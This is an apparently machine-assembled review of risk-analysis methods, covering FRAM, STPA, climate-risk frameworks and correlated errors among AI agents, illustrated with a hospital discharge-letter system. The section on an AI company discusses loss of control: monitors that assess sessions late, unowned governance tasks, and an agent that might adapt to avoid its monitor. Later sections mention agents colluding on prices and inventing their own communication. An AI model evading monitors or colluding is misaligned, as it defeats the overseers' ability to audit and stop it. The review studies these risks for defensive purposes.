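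- Clinicians are busy. They still read every draft, but they miss six unmarked errors in ten.

The expected number of wrong letters for that week is

6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.08

which is twelve times the usual figure, although none of the changes alone would have more than tripled it. The doctors, the new model and the clinicians all met the hospital's standards. One of the constraints from the STPA analysis, that the software must refuse a signature if the drug list has changed since the draft, would not help if the clinician signed before the doctor updated the list. Another, an alert about changes after the signature, would help if someone on the busy ward read it in time.

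An event tree could produce the same figures, but FRAM is useful here because it leads the analyst to consider ordinary lateness and haste, and to check whether they are likely to occur together. The staff shortage causes both, so they are likely to coincide.

The analyst could still miss the model update, because Hollnagel expects people to vary much more than technology and advises treating technology as stable unless there is a reason to think otherwise. That assumption is less suitable for a generative model than for a simple machine such as a washing machine.

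### Three methods applied to an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* when they applied FRAM to a company that develops AI and lets its staff use an AI agent to write code. They also used STPA and STECA. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes that AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

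Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic company from public documents, including safety frameworks and risk reports from real AI developers. They assumed that it had substantial safeguards. Software monitors the agent's activity and people audit a small part of it, staff review code before adding it to the shared codebase, and at least some agents run in restricted environments. They then asked what could still go wrong. They decided against a numerical model because catastrophic loss of control has never happened and there is no established way to break it down into measurable steps.

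Fleming introduced STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) in a 2015 MIT thesis. Analysts apply it to a written description of how a system is meant to run, often before the system exists. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI developers don't publish a single description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from company documents and laws, and recorded anything these sources didn't cover as missing instead of guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and classed each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

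The analysis produced about 50 items on completeness and consistency. The public documents describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so most items there concern whether a control is adequate, for example whether it is fast enough for people to review an alert about 30 minutes after the agent's activity. The documents are much thinner on governance. Four tasks have no named person or team:

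- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of AI and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model's use, or switching to a fallback
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also do not identify who writes and updates the policy behind each of the four enforcement mechanisms they describe: access controls, a list of permitted commands, automated security tests and restricted environments. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they would not notice if many small exceptions had gradually loosened a policy.

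Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive may allow a model's temporary use before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching authority to cut back its use. This finding is less clear than the others, because their own table gives the same executive the power to restrict the scope of deployment. All these findings are about gaps in the public record, and a company may well have someone in charge of each task without saying so publicly.

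The STPA part of the study covers three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent. In one scenario, the safety team shuts the agent down too late because approval takes too long or the warning arrives late.

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to model four main functions (using the agent, writing code, adding it to the codebase and monitoring the agent) and two background functions (providing infrastructure and setting policies). The decision to add code depends on the developer, the agent, the monitor and the policies. But the monitor assesses a session only after it ends, so the code may already be in use before the assessment arrives. From these couplings, the researchers derived four ways well-designed safeguards could degrade.

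| Pattern | In the AI company | Possible counterpart in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated control drift | Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never caught anything, and review rules stay the same as the amount of code grows | The checking model flags less, clinicians read faster and managers allow less time |
| Model-swap discontinuity | A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one | Clinicians look for the kinds of error that the previous drafting model made |
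| Codebase saturation | The agent's code becomes part of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later code | Signed letters return to the record, and both models work from them at the next admission |
| Rationale-anchored review | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code and confirms it instead of judging the code independently | A clinician reads a fluent summary first and then looks in the record for support |

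Correlated control drift comes closest to what Rasmussen and Hollnagel describe. The same pressures, such as the wish for productivity and growing trust in the agent, weaken every safeguard at once. It resembles a common-cause failure that develops over months. But Carlucci and colleagues could include it only by treating policy-setting as variable, although they had first classed it as stable background.

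Two of the other patterns, model swaps and anchoring, are less clearly examples of resonance. A model swap is one abrupt change. Anchoring does not require several variations to coincide, since Carlucci and colleagues say it affects even a careful reviewer. Both warnings are reasonable, but an experienced manager might have thought of them without FRAM.

### How much the study can show

Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data, so they could not tell whether any of the four patterns occurs in a real company. This is a particular problem for FRAM, because they had to rely on public documents and could only model work as imagined. They say other analysts would probably draw the system differently and find other hazards. They used language models to suggest couplings and patterns for the FRAM analysis and to generate about 250 loss scenarios for STPA. They warn that this may have influenced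 which possibilities they considered, and they describe the results as candidates for further checking. They discarded two early patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

They chose not to rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each might occur or how much harm it would do. Leaving the hazards unranked is more honest than inventing a ranking, but a company that wanted to fix one first would have to find the data itself.

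FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitor would break this assumption. All four patterns could occur without such an agent, but the analysis does not show how well the safeguards would work against one.

The study is better evidence that the methods find different things from tests of an AI model alone. A test of how well the agent writes code would not reveal that nobody has been assigned to update its permissions. The difference between FRAM and STPA is smaller. The STPA scenarios already include people trusting the agent too much and getting used to warning signs that have so far proved harmless, so analysts can also find gradual change with STPA.

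FRAM makes it easier to see several safeguards weakening together. It also covers relationships that do not involve control, which are the kind Rismani and colleagues found hard to fit into STPA. In the hospital, a late ward round affects the letter even though no one is directing anyone else. Because FRAM starts from work that goes well, an analyst is more likely to notice an informal safeguard, such as a family doctor's habit of ringing the ward, before a manager removes it to save time.

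### Checking for drift

The healthcare studies show that people can use FRAM to describe real work. To test whether FRAM predicts harm, an analyst would have to say in advance which variations are dangerous together, and someone would then have to count how often harm follows when they coincide. Explaining an accident afterwards is much easier, because every job varies and an analyst can nearly always find some variations that preceded the accident.

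Like STPA, FRAM depends on who does the analysis. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of how staff at a veterinary hospital give drugs by infusion, describes FRAM as demanding, time-consuming and subjective. For example, it can be hard to decide whether something is a precondition or a resource. Hollnagel accepts a similar ambiguity, between inputs and preconditions, as long as the item is somewhere in the model. He also claims that the method ensures a complete model wherever the analyst begins, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The software marks any aspect that has no function at the other end, but it cannot detect aspects that nobody wrote down.

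Operating data could settle some of these questions. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that AI companies track how much of the agents' activity they monitor, how long it takes to act on an alert, and how much code the agents write compared with how much reviewers can check. They also recommend checking a sample of reviews for quality and recording the number and age of exceptions to permissions.

Most of these figures show that working conditions have changed, but they don't establish that safety has. If the hospital's clinicians spend half as long on each draft, they may have become careless, or the drafts may have improved. The hospital also needs to test its safeguards directly, for example by planting errors and checking whether they are caught.

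If the hospital plants 50 errors a month and the number that clinicians miss rises from 15 to 20, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about three times in ten. If they miss 90 of 300 in one half-year and 120 of 300 in the next, the probability is about one in a hundred. The hospital should also record the dates of model updates, because a sudden jump in missed errors after an update would suggest a model-swap problem, while a slow rise between updates would suggest drift. To confirm correlated drift, it would have to find that other safeguards, such as the checking model, had weakened over the same months. If reading times fell but clinicians still caught as many planted errors as before, the hospital would have evidence that work had changed but not that it had become less safe.

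## Complex risk in climate assessment and its use for AI

Analysts who use STPA or FRAM mostly study how an organisation works and pay less attention to the people it could harm. Climate researchers have to pay close attention to who could be harmed, because the same storm may do far more damage in one town than in the next. They also have to trace how harm spreads from one part of society to another, as when a drought disrupts a city's finances. They have developed the fullest account of complex risk, and several researchers have tried to apply it to AI.

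### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for people or ecosystems. When the harm comes from climate change itself, the IPCC attributes the risk to the interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. All three must be present for the risk to exist. Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021) applies these terms to a railway in a heatwave. The heat is the hazard, the track's location relative to the heat is its exposure, and its limited tolerance of heat is its vulnerability.

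*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) advises IPCC authors on how to use the word "risk". They should not write "flood risk" if they mean only how often rivers flood, because risk also depends on what a flood does to people or ecosystems. An author who assumes that the number of people on a flood plain will stay the same should say so, because whether the risk is rising or falling may depend on that assumption. Authors do not have to quantify uncertainty, but they must give some sense of its kind and size.

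By the same reasoning, the hospital needs to know how often the drafting model gets a drug list wrong, how many patients its letters cover, and how badly a wrong drug would affect them.

### Responses that create risk

The IPCC's definition also covers harm from people's responses to climate change, such as a policy that fails or damages something else. Reisinger and colleagues treat this kind of risk separately and advise that hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not generally apply to it, because the climate may play no direct part in the harm.

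*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, by Nicholas Simpson and colleagues, including Reisinger, brings the two kinds together. It treats hazard, exposure and vulnerability as determinants of risk and adds response as a fourth. A response may be aimed at the risk itself, as when farmers irrigate fields in a hot year, or it may have another purpose, as when landowners replace food crops with crops for fuel. Deciding to do nothing also counts as a response, as does the movement of animals to cooler places.

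For example, when catches fall in the open sea, Caribbean fishers fish more in shallow water, sometimes with methods that damage coral reefs. A reef reduces the energy of incoming waves by 97 per cent on average, so the fishers' response to one risk leaves their own homes less protected from hurricanes.

Researchers had previously treated the ability to respond as part of vulnerability. Simpson and colleagues separate the two so that assessors consider specific actions someone could choose. The separation also helps explain why officials sometimes fail to act on a known danger. For example, a council that plans to move houses away from the coast may reduce the risk from the sea but lose the next election.

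Unlike the IPCC, Simpson and colleagues use "risk" for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Reisinger and colleagues would call a possible benefit an opportunity. The wider usage is confusing in ordinary English, but it is useful here because most responses do some good and some harm. An assessor who recorded only the harm would make even worthwhile responses look like mistakes.

### Three categories and three kinds of interaction

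Each determinant consists of drivers. Heavy rain is a driver of hazard, for example, and a lack of shelter is a driver of vulnerability. Simpson and colleagues sort risk assessments into three categories according to how many interactions they cover:

- **Category 1** has one driver for each determinant of a single risk.
- **Category 2** has several drivers for each determinant, and these drivers affect one another.
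- **Category 3** has several risks that affect one another, including risks unrelated to the climate.

The European heatwave of 2018 shows the difference between the first two categories. A category 1 assessment of the railways might cover the extreme heat, how much heat the rails could tolerate and how long they stayed hot. Simpson and colleagues' example of a response is the restrictions on shipping, an alternative to rail. Low water in the rivers caused those restrictions, so even the simplest category includes a second hazard, drought, and the boundary between the categories is evidently not sharp.

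A category 2 assessment would include the drought explicitly. In Attica, Greece, heat, drought and strong winds together produced wildfires that killed more than 100 people. An early spring had made conditions worse because plants grew more and dried out the soil faster. Poor coordination of evacuation and firefighting also contributed.

Interactions can also reduce a risk. While northern and central Europe were dry that summer, southern Europe had more rain than usual, and its good harvests prevented larger increases in food prices. Adding up the losses region by region would have overestimated the risk to consumers.

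The researchers also wanted to clarify the vocabulary. They searched three recent IPCC reports and found at least a dozen terms for complicated risks besides the two that the IPCC had defined. They proposed three kinds of interaction, which can occur between drivers or between whole risks.

| Interaction | Meaning | Climate example | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Independent drivers or risks occur together | An earthquake and a drought hit the same area | Flu fills the wards in the week of a model update |
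| Compound | Drivers or risks affect each other, in one or both directions | People shelter from a storm in a crowded centre during the Covid-19 pandemic | Clinicians trust the checking model and read less closely |
| Cascade | One risk triggers others, which may trigger more | Drought kills trees, which makes wildfires and then landslides more likely | A wrong letter enters the record and causes errors at the next admission |

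### Cape Town's water

Simpson and colleagues use Cape Town's drought from 2015 to 2018 to illustrate category 3. Human greenhouse gas emissions had made the weather that caused it three times more likely. The city was slow to act, partly because it had few other sources of water and partly because declaring a disaster was politically risky. By early 2018, officials faced a possible "day zero", when the city of four million people would run out of water. They expected the shortage to lead to risks to health, the economy and security.

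Wealthy residents responded by paying for private water supplies. This protected their households but sharply reduced the city's income from water sales, much of which had come from them. Tourism was also at risk. The city therefore had less money when it needed to pay for expensive measures such as desalination and pumping groundwater, which made those measures more controversial. Some of the proposed pumping also threatened local ecosystems.

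No planning scenario written before the drought included this combination of risks. Officials wrote an emergency plan meant to be detailed enough for individual streets, but they did not know how one failure would lead to another.

Looking at several risks together led the city to a response it might otherwise have undervalued. Invasive plants in the river catchments use a lot of water, and clearing them was the most cost-effective way to increase the supply. Clearing them also reduces the risk of wildfire, protects native species and creates jobs. A water engineer who compared only litres per unit of cost would not have counted those other benefits.

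The case is less useful as a test of the framework, because Simpson and colleagues wrote it after the events and could draw arrows between things they knew had happened. They also struggled to apply their own terms. They describe the losses of water revenue and tourism as an aggregate, but aggregates are supposed to be independent, and these losses shared the drought as what engineers would call a common cause.

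### The hospital in all three categories

Suppose the hospital begins with a category 1 assessment of the risk that a wrong drug list harms a patient. The hazard is a letter that lists a drug the ward has stopped. The exposure is the 20,000 patients who go home each year, and the vulnerability is kidney disease, which makes many drugs more dangerous. The response is a new rule that a second clinician reads every letter before it goes out.

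At present, clinicians miss three in ten of the errors left in a draft that the checking model has passed. If two clinicians each missed three in ten independently, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the errors would get through. But each reader knows that a colleague also reads the letter. If both therefore read less closely and miss six in ten, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the errors get through, compared with 0.3 for one reader. Requiring a second reading makes letters less safe if each reader misses more than √0.3, or about 55 per cent, of the errors. It also takes up clinicians' time. An assessor who listed the second reading only as a safeguard would overlook both effects.

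In a category 2 assessment, the hospital considers several drivers of vulnerability and how they relate to the hazard. Suppose one patient in ten has both kidney disease and a long drug list. A wrong letter harms three in ten of these frail patients but only one in fifty of the others. If errors were spread evenly, 100 wrong letters would harm

10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.02 = 4.8 patients

But the drafting model makes more mistakes with long drug lists. If 40 of the 100 wrong letters concern frail patients, the expected harm is

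40 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.02 = 13.2 patients

or nearly three times as much, with the same number of errors. There is a general formula for this kind of compounding. Let e be the chance that a patient's letter is wrong, and v the chance that a wrong letter would harm that patient. Averaged over all patients,

expected harm = (average e × average v) + covariance of e and v

The covariance is positive when letters go wrong most often for the patients whom errors would harm most. Multiplying one overall hazard score by one overall vulnerability score omits this covariance, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the harm in this example.

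For category 3, the hospital has to compare risks that different departments manage. The IT department has listed an outage at the company that runs the drafting model as a minor problem, because doctors can write the letters themselves, as they used to. The training department has noted that new doctors no longer learn to write discharge summaries, which also seems minor because the system writes the drafts.

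Suppose a doctor used to need 20 minutes to write a discharge summary and now, out of practice, needs 45. With 55 discharges a day, writing the summaries during an outage would once have taken about 18 hours of doctors' time a day, but now takes about 41. If the wards can spare 20 hours a day, doctors could once have finished every summary, but now they finish fewer than half. Patients wait in their beds for their summaries, so the emergency department has nowhere to put new arrivals. The outage has cascaded into a risk to those new arrivals, who have no connection with the summaries.

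A more reliable provider makes this worse in one respect, because doctors get even less practice between outages. The hospital could ask doctors on the wards to write letters themselves one day a month, but this also has drawbacks, since it takes them away from patients and brings back typing mistakes.

### From climate risk to the EU's AI Act

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, adapted the framework for the EU's AI Act, then still in draft. The draft sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, mainly by field of use. Novelli and colleagues objected that the same system can be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another, and proposed assigning the categories to risk scenarios instead. Each scenario describes a particular use, with its determinants, drivers and links to other risks.

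Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant in a criminal trial will reoffend.

| Part of the scenario | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An opaque model; unreliable predictions; old or incomplete data; a score that does not measure what it should |
| Exposure | Defendants; legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, poverty and education; judges and lawyers who do not understand the software |
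| Response | Standards for data; human oversight; rules against using postcodes, which can reveal ethnic or social background |
| Other risks | Lawsuits over unjustly long detention, which could discourage investment |

The hazard drivers can compound. Poor data may make the software overestimate the danger from one ethnic group, and if the model is opaque, nobody can easily find the mistake. The harm is greater where the courts or the police already discriminate against that group.

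Novelli and colleagues redefined "response" to mean mainly existing measures that reduce risk. They acknowledge that responses can also increase risk, but every response in this example is a protection. They put the harm that regulation might do, such as the loss of a useful product, in a separate class of "ancillary" risks. An assessor using this scheme could easily record the hospital's second reader as a protection without asking whether it works.

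The three kinds of interaction were hard to apply consistently here too. Novelli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses skin cancer, combined with outdated liability law. They introduce it as an aggregate, then say that the risks compound because unclear liability makes the misdiagnoses worse. If specialists cannot label their own examples consistently, different assessors probably won't agree on the labels either.

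#### Turning a scenario into a category

An assessor classifies a scenario by estimating how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, then looking up the result in a matrix. Severity has five levels, from negligible to major, and likelihood has five bands of 20 percentage points each. A major harm counts as a limited risk in the lowest likelihood band and as unacceptable in the top three.

The bands are far too wide for most safety work, because the lowest one includes both one chance in ten and one in a million. Novelli and colleagues also don't specify the period or number of uses that a probability should cover. Suppose the hospital sends ten dangerous letters a year, and each could cause major harm. The chance that any one letter is dangerous is 0.05 per cent, which makes the system a limited risk, but the chance of at least one in a year is over 99.9 per cent, which makes it unacceptable.

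The assessor then checks whether the restrictions that come with the category are proportionate. Novelli and colleagues take this test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. A restriction that harms one value must actually promote another, and there must be no equally effective restriction that does less harm. Finally, the good it does must be important enough to justify the harm. They express this last comparison as a formula:

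W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

x is the value the AI system serves, such as public safety, and y is the value it threatens, such as privacy. I measures how much the restrictions interfere with x, and C measures how important it is to protect y in this scenario. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general importance of the two values. Each number comes from a scale of 1, 2, 4 and 16, although two of the worked sums include an 8. If W is between 1 and 4, the category is suitable. A result above 4 suggests that the restrictions are too strict, and a result below 1 suggests that they are too weak.

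Novelli and colleagues suppose that the software that predicts reoffending is in the unacceptable category, so I is 16, and they set the other three numbers at 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban is just proportionate. But if an assessor lowers one number in the denominator by a single step, from 4 to 2, the result is 8 and the ban is too strict. No measurement could settle whether the right number is 2 or 4, because it represents how much a principle of criminal law matters. They accept that nobody can fix such numbers in advance, and they also allow comparisons without numbers. Two people can use the formula to find which judgement they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

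#### Language models without a fixed purpose

Novelli and colleagues think scenarios are especially useful for general-purpose AI, including large language models like those behind ChatGPT. Nobody can know which rights a model will affect without knowing how it will be used. They argue that scenarios seem to be the only way to avoid treating all such models alike.

One good reason to assess uses separately from models is that a language model's opacity and poor training data are hazards in almost every use, so listing them does little to explain any particular risk. For a model used in a hospital, the list becomes informative once it includes frail patients and tired clinicians. However, assessors can only write scenarios for uses they have thought of.

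### Which part of the risk is largest

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) use disaster research more modestly in *AI-Related Risk*. They keep the original three components and ask which one contributes most to the risk of a given AI system.

Hazard contributes most to risk when a single mistake can cause severe harm, as with AI systems that diagnose cancer, advise courts or select targets in war. Exposure contributes most with the recommender systems that choose what people see online, because each recommendation does little harm but the systems influence enormous numbers of people. Vulnerability contributes most with social robots for older people or autistic children. The robots' errors are usually social blunders, and few people use them at once, but those people are easier to hurt or mislead.

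Separating risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability helps in choosing a remedy. People can't prevent a volcanic eruption, but they can sometimes eliminate a technological hazard, as several countries did by banning asbestos. They can also reduce exposure by closing a damaged bridge, or vulnerability by installing a spam filter. Zanotti and colleagues add that these components still interact. For instance, a recommender system may exploit the weaknesses of some of its many users to sell them things.

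The hospital's letters do not fit neatly under any of the three headings, because most errors in them are small, the system covers every patient who goes home, and many of those patients are frail. The hospital would probably do better to compare remedies directly than to argue about which component is largest.

Language models are also harder to classify because one model can give a wrong diagnosis, make a bad financial forecast or help write malicious software. Zanotti and colleagues call them "multi-hazard systems". When ChatGPT appeared and gained a million users in five days, people had little experience with large-scale use of language models. Studying past failures has limited value because people keep finding new uses for the models.

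Even so, assessors can limit hazards they have not identified. They can keep language models out of settings where any error could be fatal, or release them to a small group first and watch what happens. Zanotti and colleagues note that a small release can miss some risks, which appear only when very many people use a system. A hospital that tried the drafting model on one ward for three months would learn how often the model made mistakes, but not whether family doctors stop ringing about odd letters, because people would still write most of the letters those doctors received.

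### Small harms that build up

A category 3 assessment can cover risks that interact over decades. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies this idea to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline humanity could never recover from. People who worry about this risk usually imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI system taking over the resources humans depend on. Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe could also come from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event causes a permanent collapse. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis.

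The argument depends on four premises:

1. Many different AI systems each do some local damage.
2. The damage spreads along particular routes, for example from financial markets to employment.
3. Different kinds of damage make each other worse as they spread.
4. The accumulated damage leaves society less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability.

If all four hold for long enough, society could collapse after a shock that it would once have survived.

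Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which AI systems have flooded public debate with convincing fakes, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

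The story does not isolate the effect of accumulation very well. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for even a healthy society, so much of the harm could come from the attack itself. A smaller trigger would illustrate this better, such as a regional power cut that a more trusting society would have handled in a week.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. The pandemic supports the claim that harm can spread, but it is an awkward example because it did not cause an unrecoverable collapse. Connections also help societies recover, as when one region's harvest makes up for a crop failure in another.

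Another objection is that such a pathway is too complex to track or predict. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor how AI's effects combine and to look for signs that society is approaching a critical threshold. She also recommends computer simulations, but acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and validate models of these feedbacks and that nobody knows which early warning signs to look for.

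A toy calculation shows why the hypothesis is hard to test. Suppose AI systems do one unit of new damage to society each year, and a fraction r of the existing damage remains from one year to the next:

damage this year = r × damage last year + 1

Suppose damage starts at 1 unit in the first year, and each year's new damage is r times the previous year's. If r is 0.9, total damage levels off at 10 units. If r is 1.05, it grows without limit. Yet after four years, the totals are only about 3.4 and 4.3. Researchers would need fairly accurate measurements to tell the two cases apart, and nobody has a unit that combines lost jobs, fake news and hacked appliances. The problem is harder under Kasirzadeh's fourth premise, because r would rise as damage accumulated, and a decade of stability would then be weak evidence that the future was safe.

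She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. However, the accumulative hypothesis has no single measurable quantity like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

Some of its premises are easier to test. For example, researchers could examine whether places with little trust in public information take longer to recover from power cuts, or whether people who lose their jobs to automation become easier to manipulate. The results could support or weaken individual premises. They would not establish the probability of a global collapse, but they would be more useful than another scenario set in 2040.

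### Why AI hazards are harder to measure

Researchers could estimate how much emissions had increased the chance of Cape Town's drought because they had weather records and physical models of the atmosphere. Those models rely on laws of physics that stay the same, whereas the hospital's drafting model may change by next year.

Greater exposure can also increase an AI hazard, which is not true of many natural hazards. The number of people who live near a volcano does not affect when it erupts, but if hundreds of hospitals adopt one drafting model, criminals have more reason to look for ways to attack it. An assessor who estimates hazard, exposure and vulnerability separately and then combines them may therefore get the wrong answer, even if each estimate was right when it was made.

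AI risk assessment differs less from climate risk assessment when the risk depends on how people respond. No physical model could have predicted that rich households in Cape Town would buy their own water supplies, or how voters would react to the city's plans. For risks like these, Simpson and colleagues recommend scenarios, causal diagrams based on expert judgement, and tests of how well a plan would work in many possible futures. People who assess AI can use the same techniques, but they mostly lack a well-measured hazard to start from.

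Simpson and colleagues give no general rule for combining the four determinants into a number, or for deciding when an assessor has included enough drivers. Their framework is more useful as a guide to what to assess. The hospital would use it to examine which patients its errors affect, whether its safeguards cause harm, and how risks in different departments interact. Simpson and colleagues also suggest choosing a category at the outset and updating the assessment as knowledge improves. If the hospital labelled its assessment "category 1", readers would at least know that it had not studied most of the interactions.

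Another IPCC practice would carry over well to AI. Reisinger and colleagues explain that an assessor may be highly confident that more warming will increase a risk without being confident about how high the risk will be at a particular temperature. The hospital can likewise be fairly sure that an outage will do more harm the longer its doctors have gone without writing summaries, even if it cannot say how much more.

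The hospital can also measure part of that cascade by turning off the drafting model on one ward for a day, timing how long doctors take to write the letters, and counting their mistakes. The measured time would replace the guess of 45 minutes. The hospital would still not know how often the provider will fail, or what a week-long outage would do if neighbouring hospitals used the same provider.

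## When many AI agents interact

Hospitals that use the same AI provider share the risk of an outage, and their systems can also make the same mistakes in the same week while the service appears to be working. AI agents make this more serious because they act as well as write, and one agent's order, message or record entry can become another agent's input before a person sees it. Testing agents one at a time shows how often each makes mistakes, but not whether they make mistakes together or whether one agent's mistake leads to others.

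### A hundred agents with similar errors

Suppose 100 hospitals each have an AI agent that forecasts how many crates of a drug the hospital will need next week and orders them from the same supplier. Some agents order too much and others too little. The supplier only has to meet the total, so errors that cancel out do no harm.

How much they cancel depends on the variance of each agent's error, s (here, the average squared error), and on the correlation between the errors of any two agents, r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. For N agents, the variance of the average error is

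s/N + ((N − 1)/N) × r × s

As N grows, this falls towards r × s, and adding agents cannot bring it lower. In the beta-factor model, shared causes similarly limit the value of extra safeguards. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the variance.

| Agents | Typical error of one hospital | Variance of the average error, 100 hospitals | Typical error in the total order |
|---|---|---|---|
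| s = 1, r = 0 | 1 crate | 0.01 | 10 crates |
| s = 1, r = 0.3 | 1 crate | 0.307 | 55 crates |
| s = 0.5, r = 0.8 | 0.7 crates | 0.401 | 63 crates |

A hospital that tested these agents on its own records would rightly choose the ones with s = 0.5, because they make smaller errors. But if all 100 hospitals replaced agents that had r = 0.3 with these, the supplier would face larger errors than before. With six hospitals, the supplier would face equally large errors from either kind of agent, and with fewer than six, the switch would make those errors smaller.

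To measure r, someone has to give several agents the same cases and compare their errors. A hospital choosing an agent for itself has little reason to do this.

### Errors that cause further errors

The formula for the average leaves out any influence of one agent on another. Suppose a discharge letter lists a drug that the ward has stopped, and agents at the pharmacy, the family doctor's practice and elsewhere read the letter and copy the drug into their own records. Other agents then read those records. If each error causes R further errors on average, and R is below 1, the expected total is

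1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

One original error leads to an expected total of 10 errors when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit in this model, although in practice the spread would eventually stop because there would be no records left to affect.

R can change even if every agent stays the same. Suppose ten agents read each agent's output, and each has a 9 per cent chance of copying an error. R is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. If the hospitals give one more agent access to every output, R rises to 0.99 and the expected total increases tenfold. A twelfth reader raises R to 1.08. A test of any single agent would give the same result in all three cases, since each still copies 9 per cent of the errors it reads.

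A short trial could easily miss the change. Even with eleven readers, about 35 per cent of errors would not spread at all, and most of the others would die out after a few copies. The large average comes from a few very long chains. The hospitals would have to track roughly 400 errors to distinguish an R of 0.9 from 0.99 with reasonable confidence.

### Other ways for agents to interact

Agents can also cause harm without making what a tester would call an error. A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In the hospital, miscoordination might mean that the ward's agent and the family doctor's agent each leave a blood test for the other to order. Conflict might arise if the ward's agent tried to send a patient to a care home as soon as possible while the care home's agent tried to delay the arrival. The agents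 of several drug suppliers might collude by settling on high prices at the hospital's expense.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, concentrates on harm to large parts of society. It includes two hypothetical scenarios. The first is set in a smart grid, an electricity network in which software helps match supply with demand. Trading agents copy one another and make prices unstable, keep prices high without an explicit agreement, or develop their own ways of communicating. In the second, agents that work in social welfare end up giving people what amounts to a social score.

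These scenarios are based on research about intelligent systems, but they describe events that have not happened and do not indicate how likely those events are. They are useful for finding things to test. For example, Darius and colleagues include chaotic markets caused by interactions among different kinds of agent, so a regulator should not assume that variety always makes a group of agents more stable.

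### Traders with the same information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured correlation directly. They gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a financial asset, which varied in the gap between its price and its fair value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model made five trading decisions per description, and the researchers averaged them. They then removed the part of each averaged decision that the gap explained and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

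The remainders were more strongly correlated when the two models in a pair were more capable, as measured by either of two general benchmarks. Capability was still a strong predictor after the researchers allowed for whether the same company had made both models, which had no significant effect. The variance of the average remainder could not fall below about 0.010 however many models the researchers combined, compared with 0.021 for a single model. In the notation above, r was a little under 0.5.

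The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each model appears in six of them. Higher correlation also does not by itself make a group worse. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor, r × s, rises only if correlation increases faster than the individual variance falls. If the better agents in the supplier example had r = 0.5 instead of 0.8, the variance of their average error would be about 0.25, and the supplier would be better off with them. The experiment is good evidence that r increases with capability, but it does not establish that r × s also increases.

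The researchers then simulated a market over 100 rounds. The asset's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random with traders based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, testing one model at a time. The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the fair value. When they were the only traders, the gap was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly.

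The same similarity did harm when the traders shared false information. In another version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only language-model traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders. When the comments were ordinary and mixed, all of the models' orders pushed the price towards the fair value. With the false comments, only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders did so, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's.

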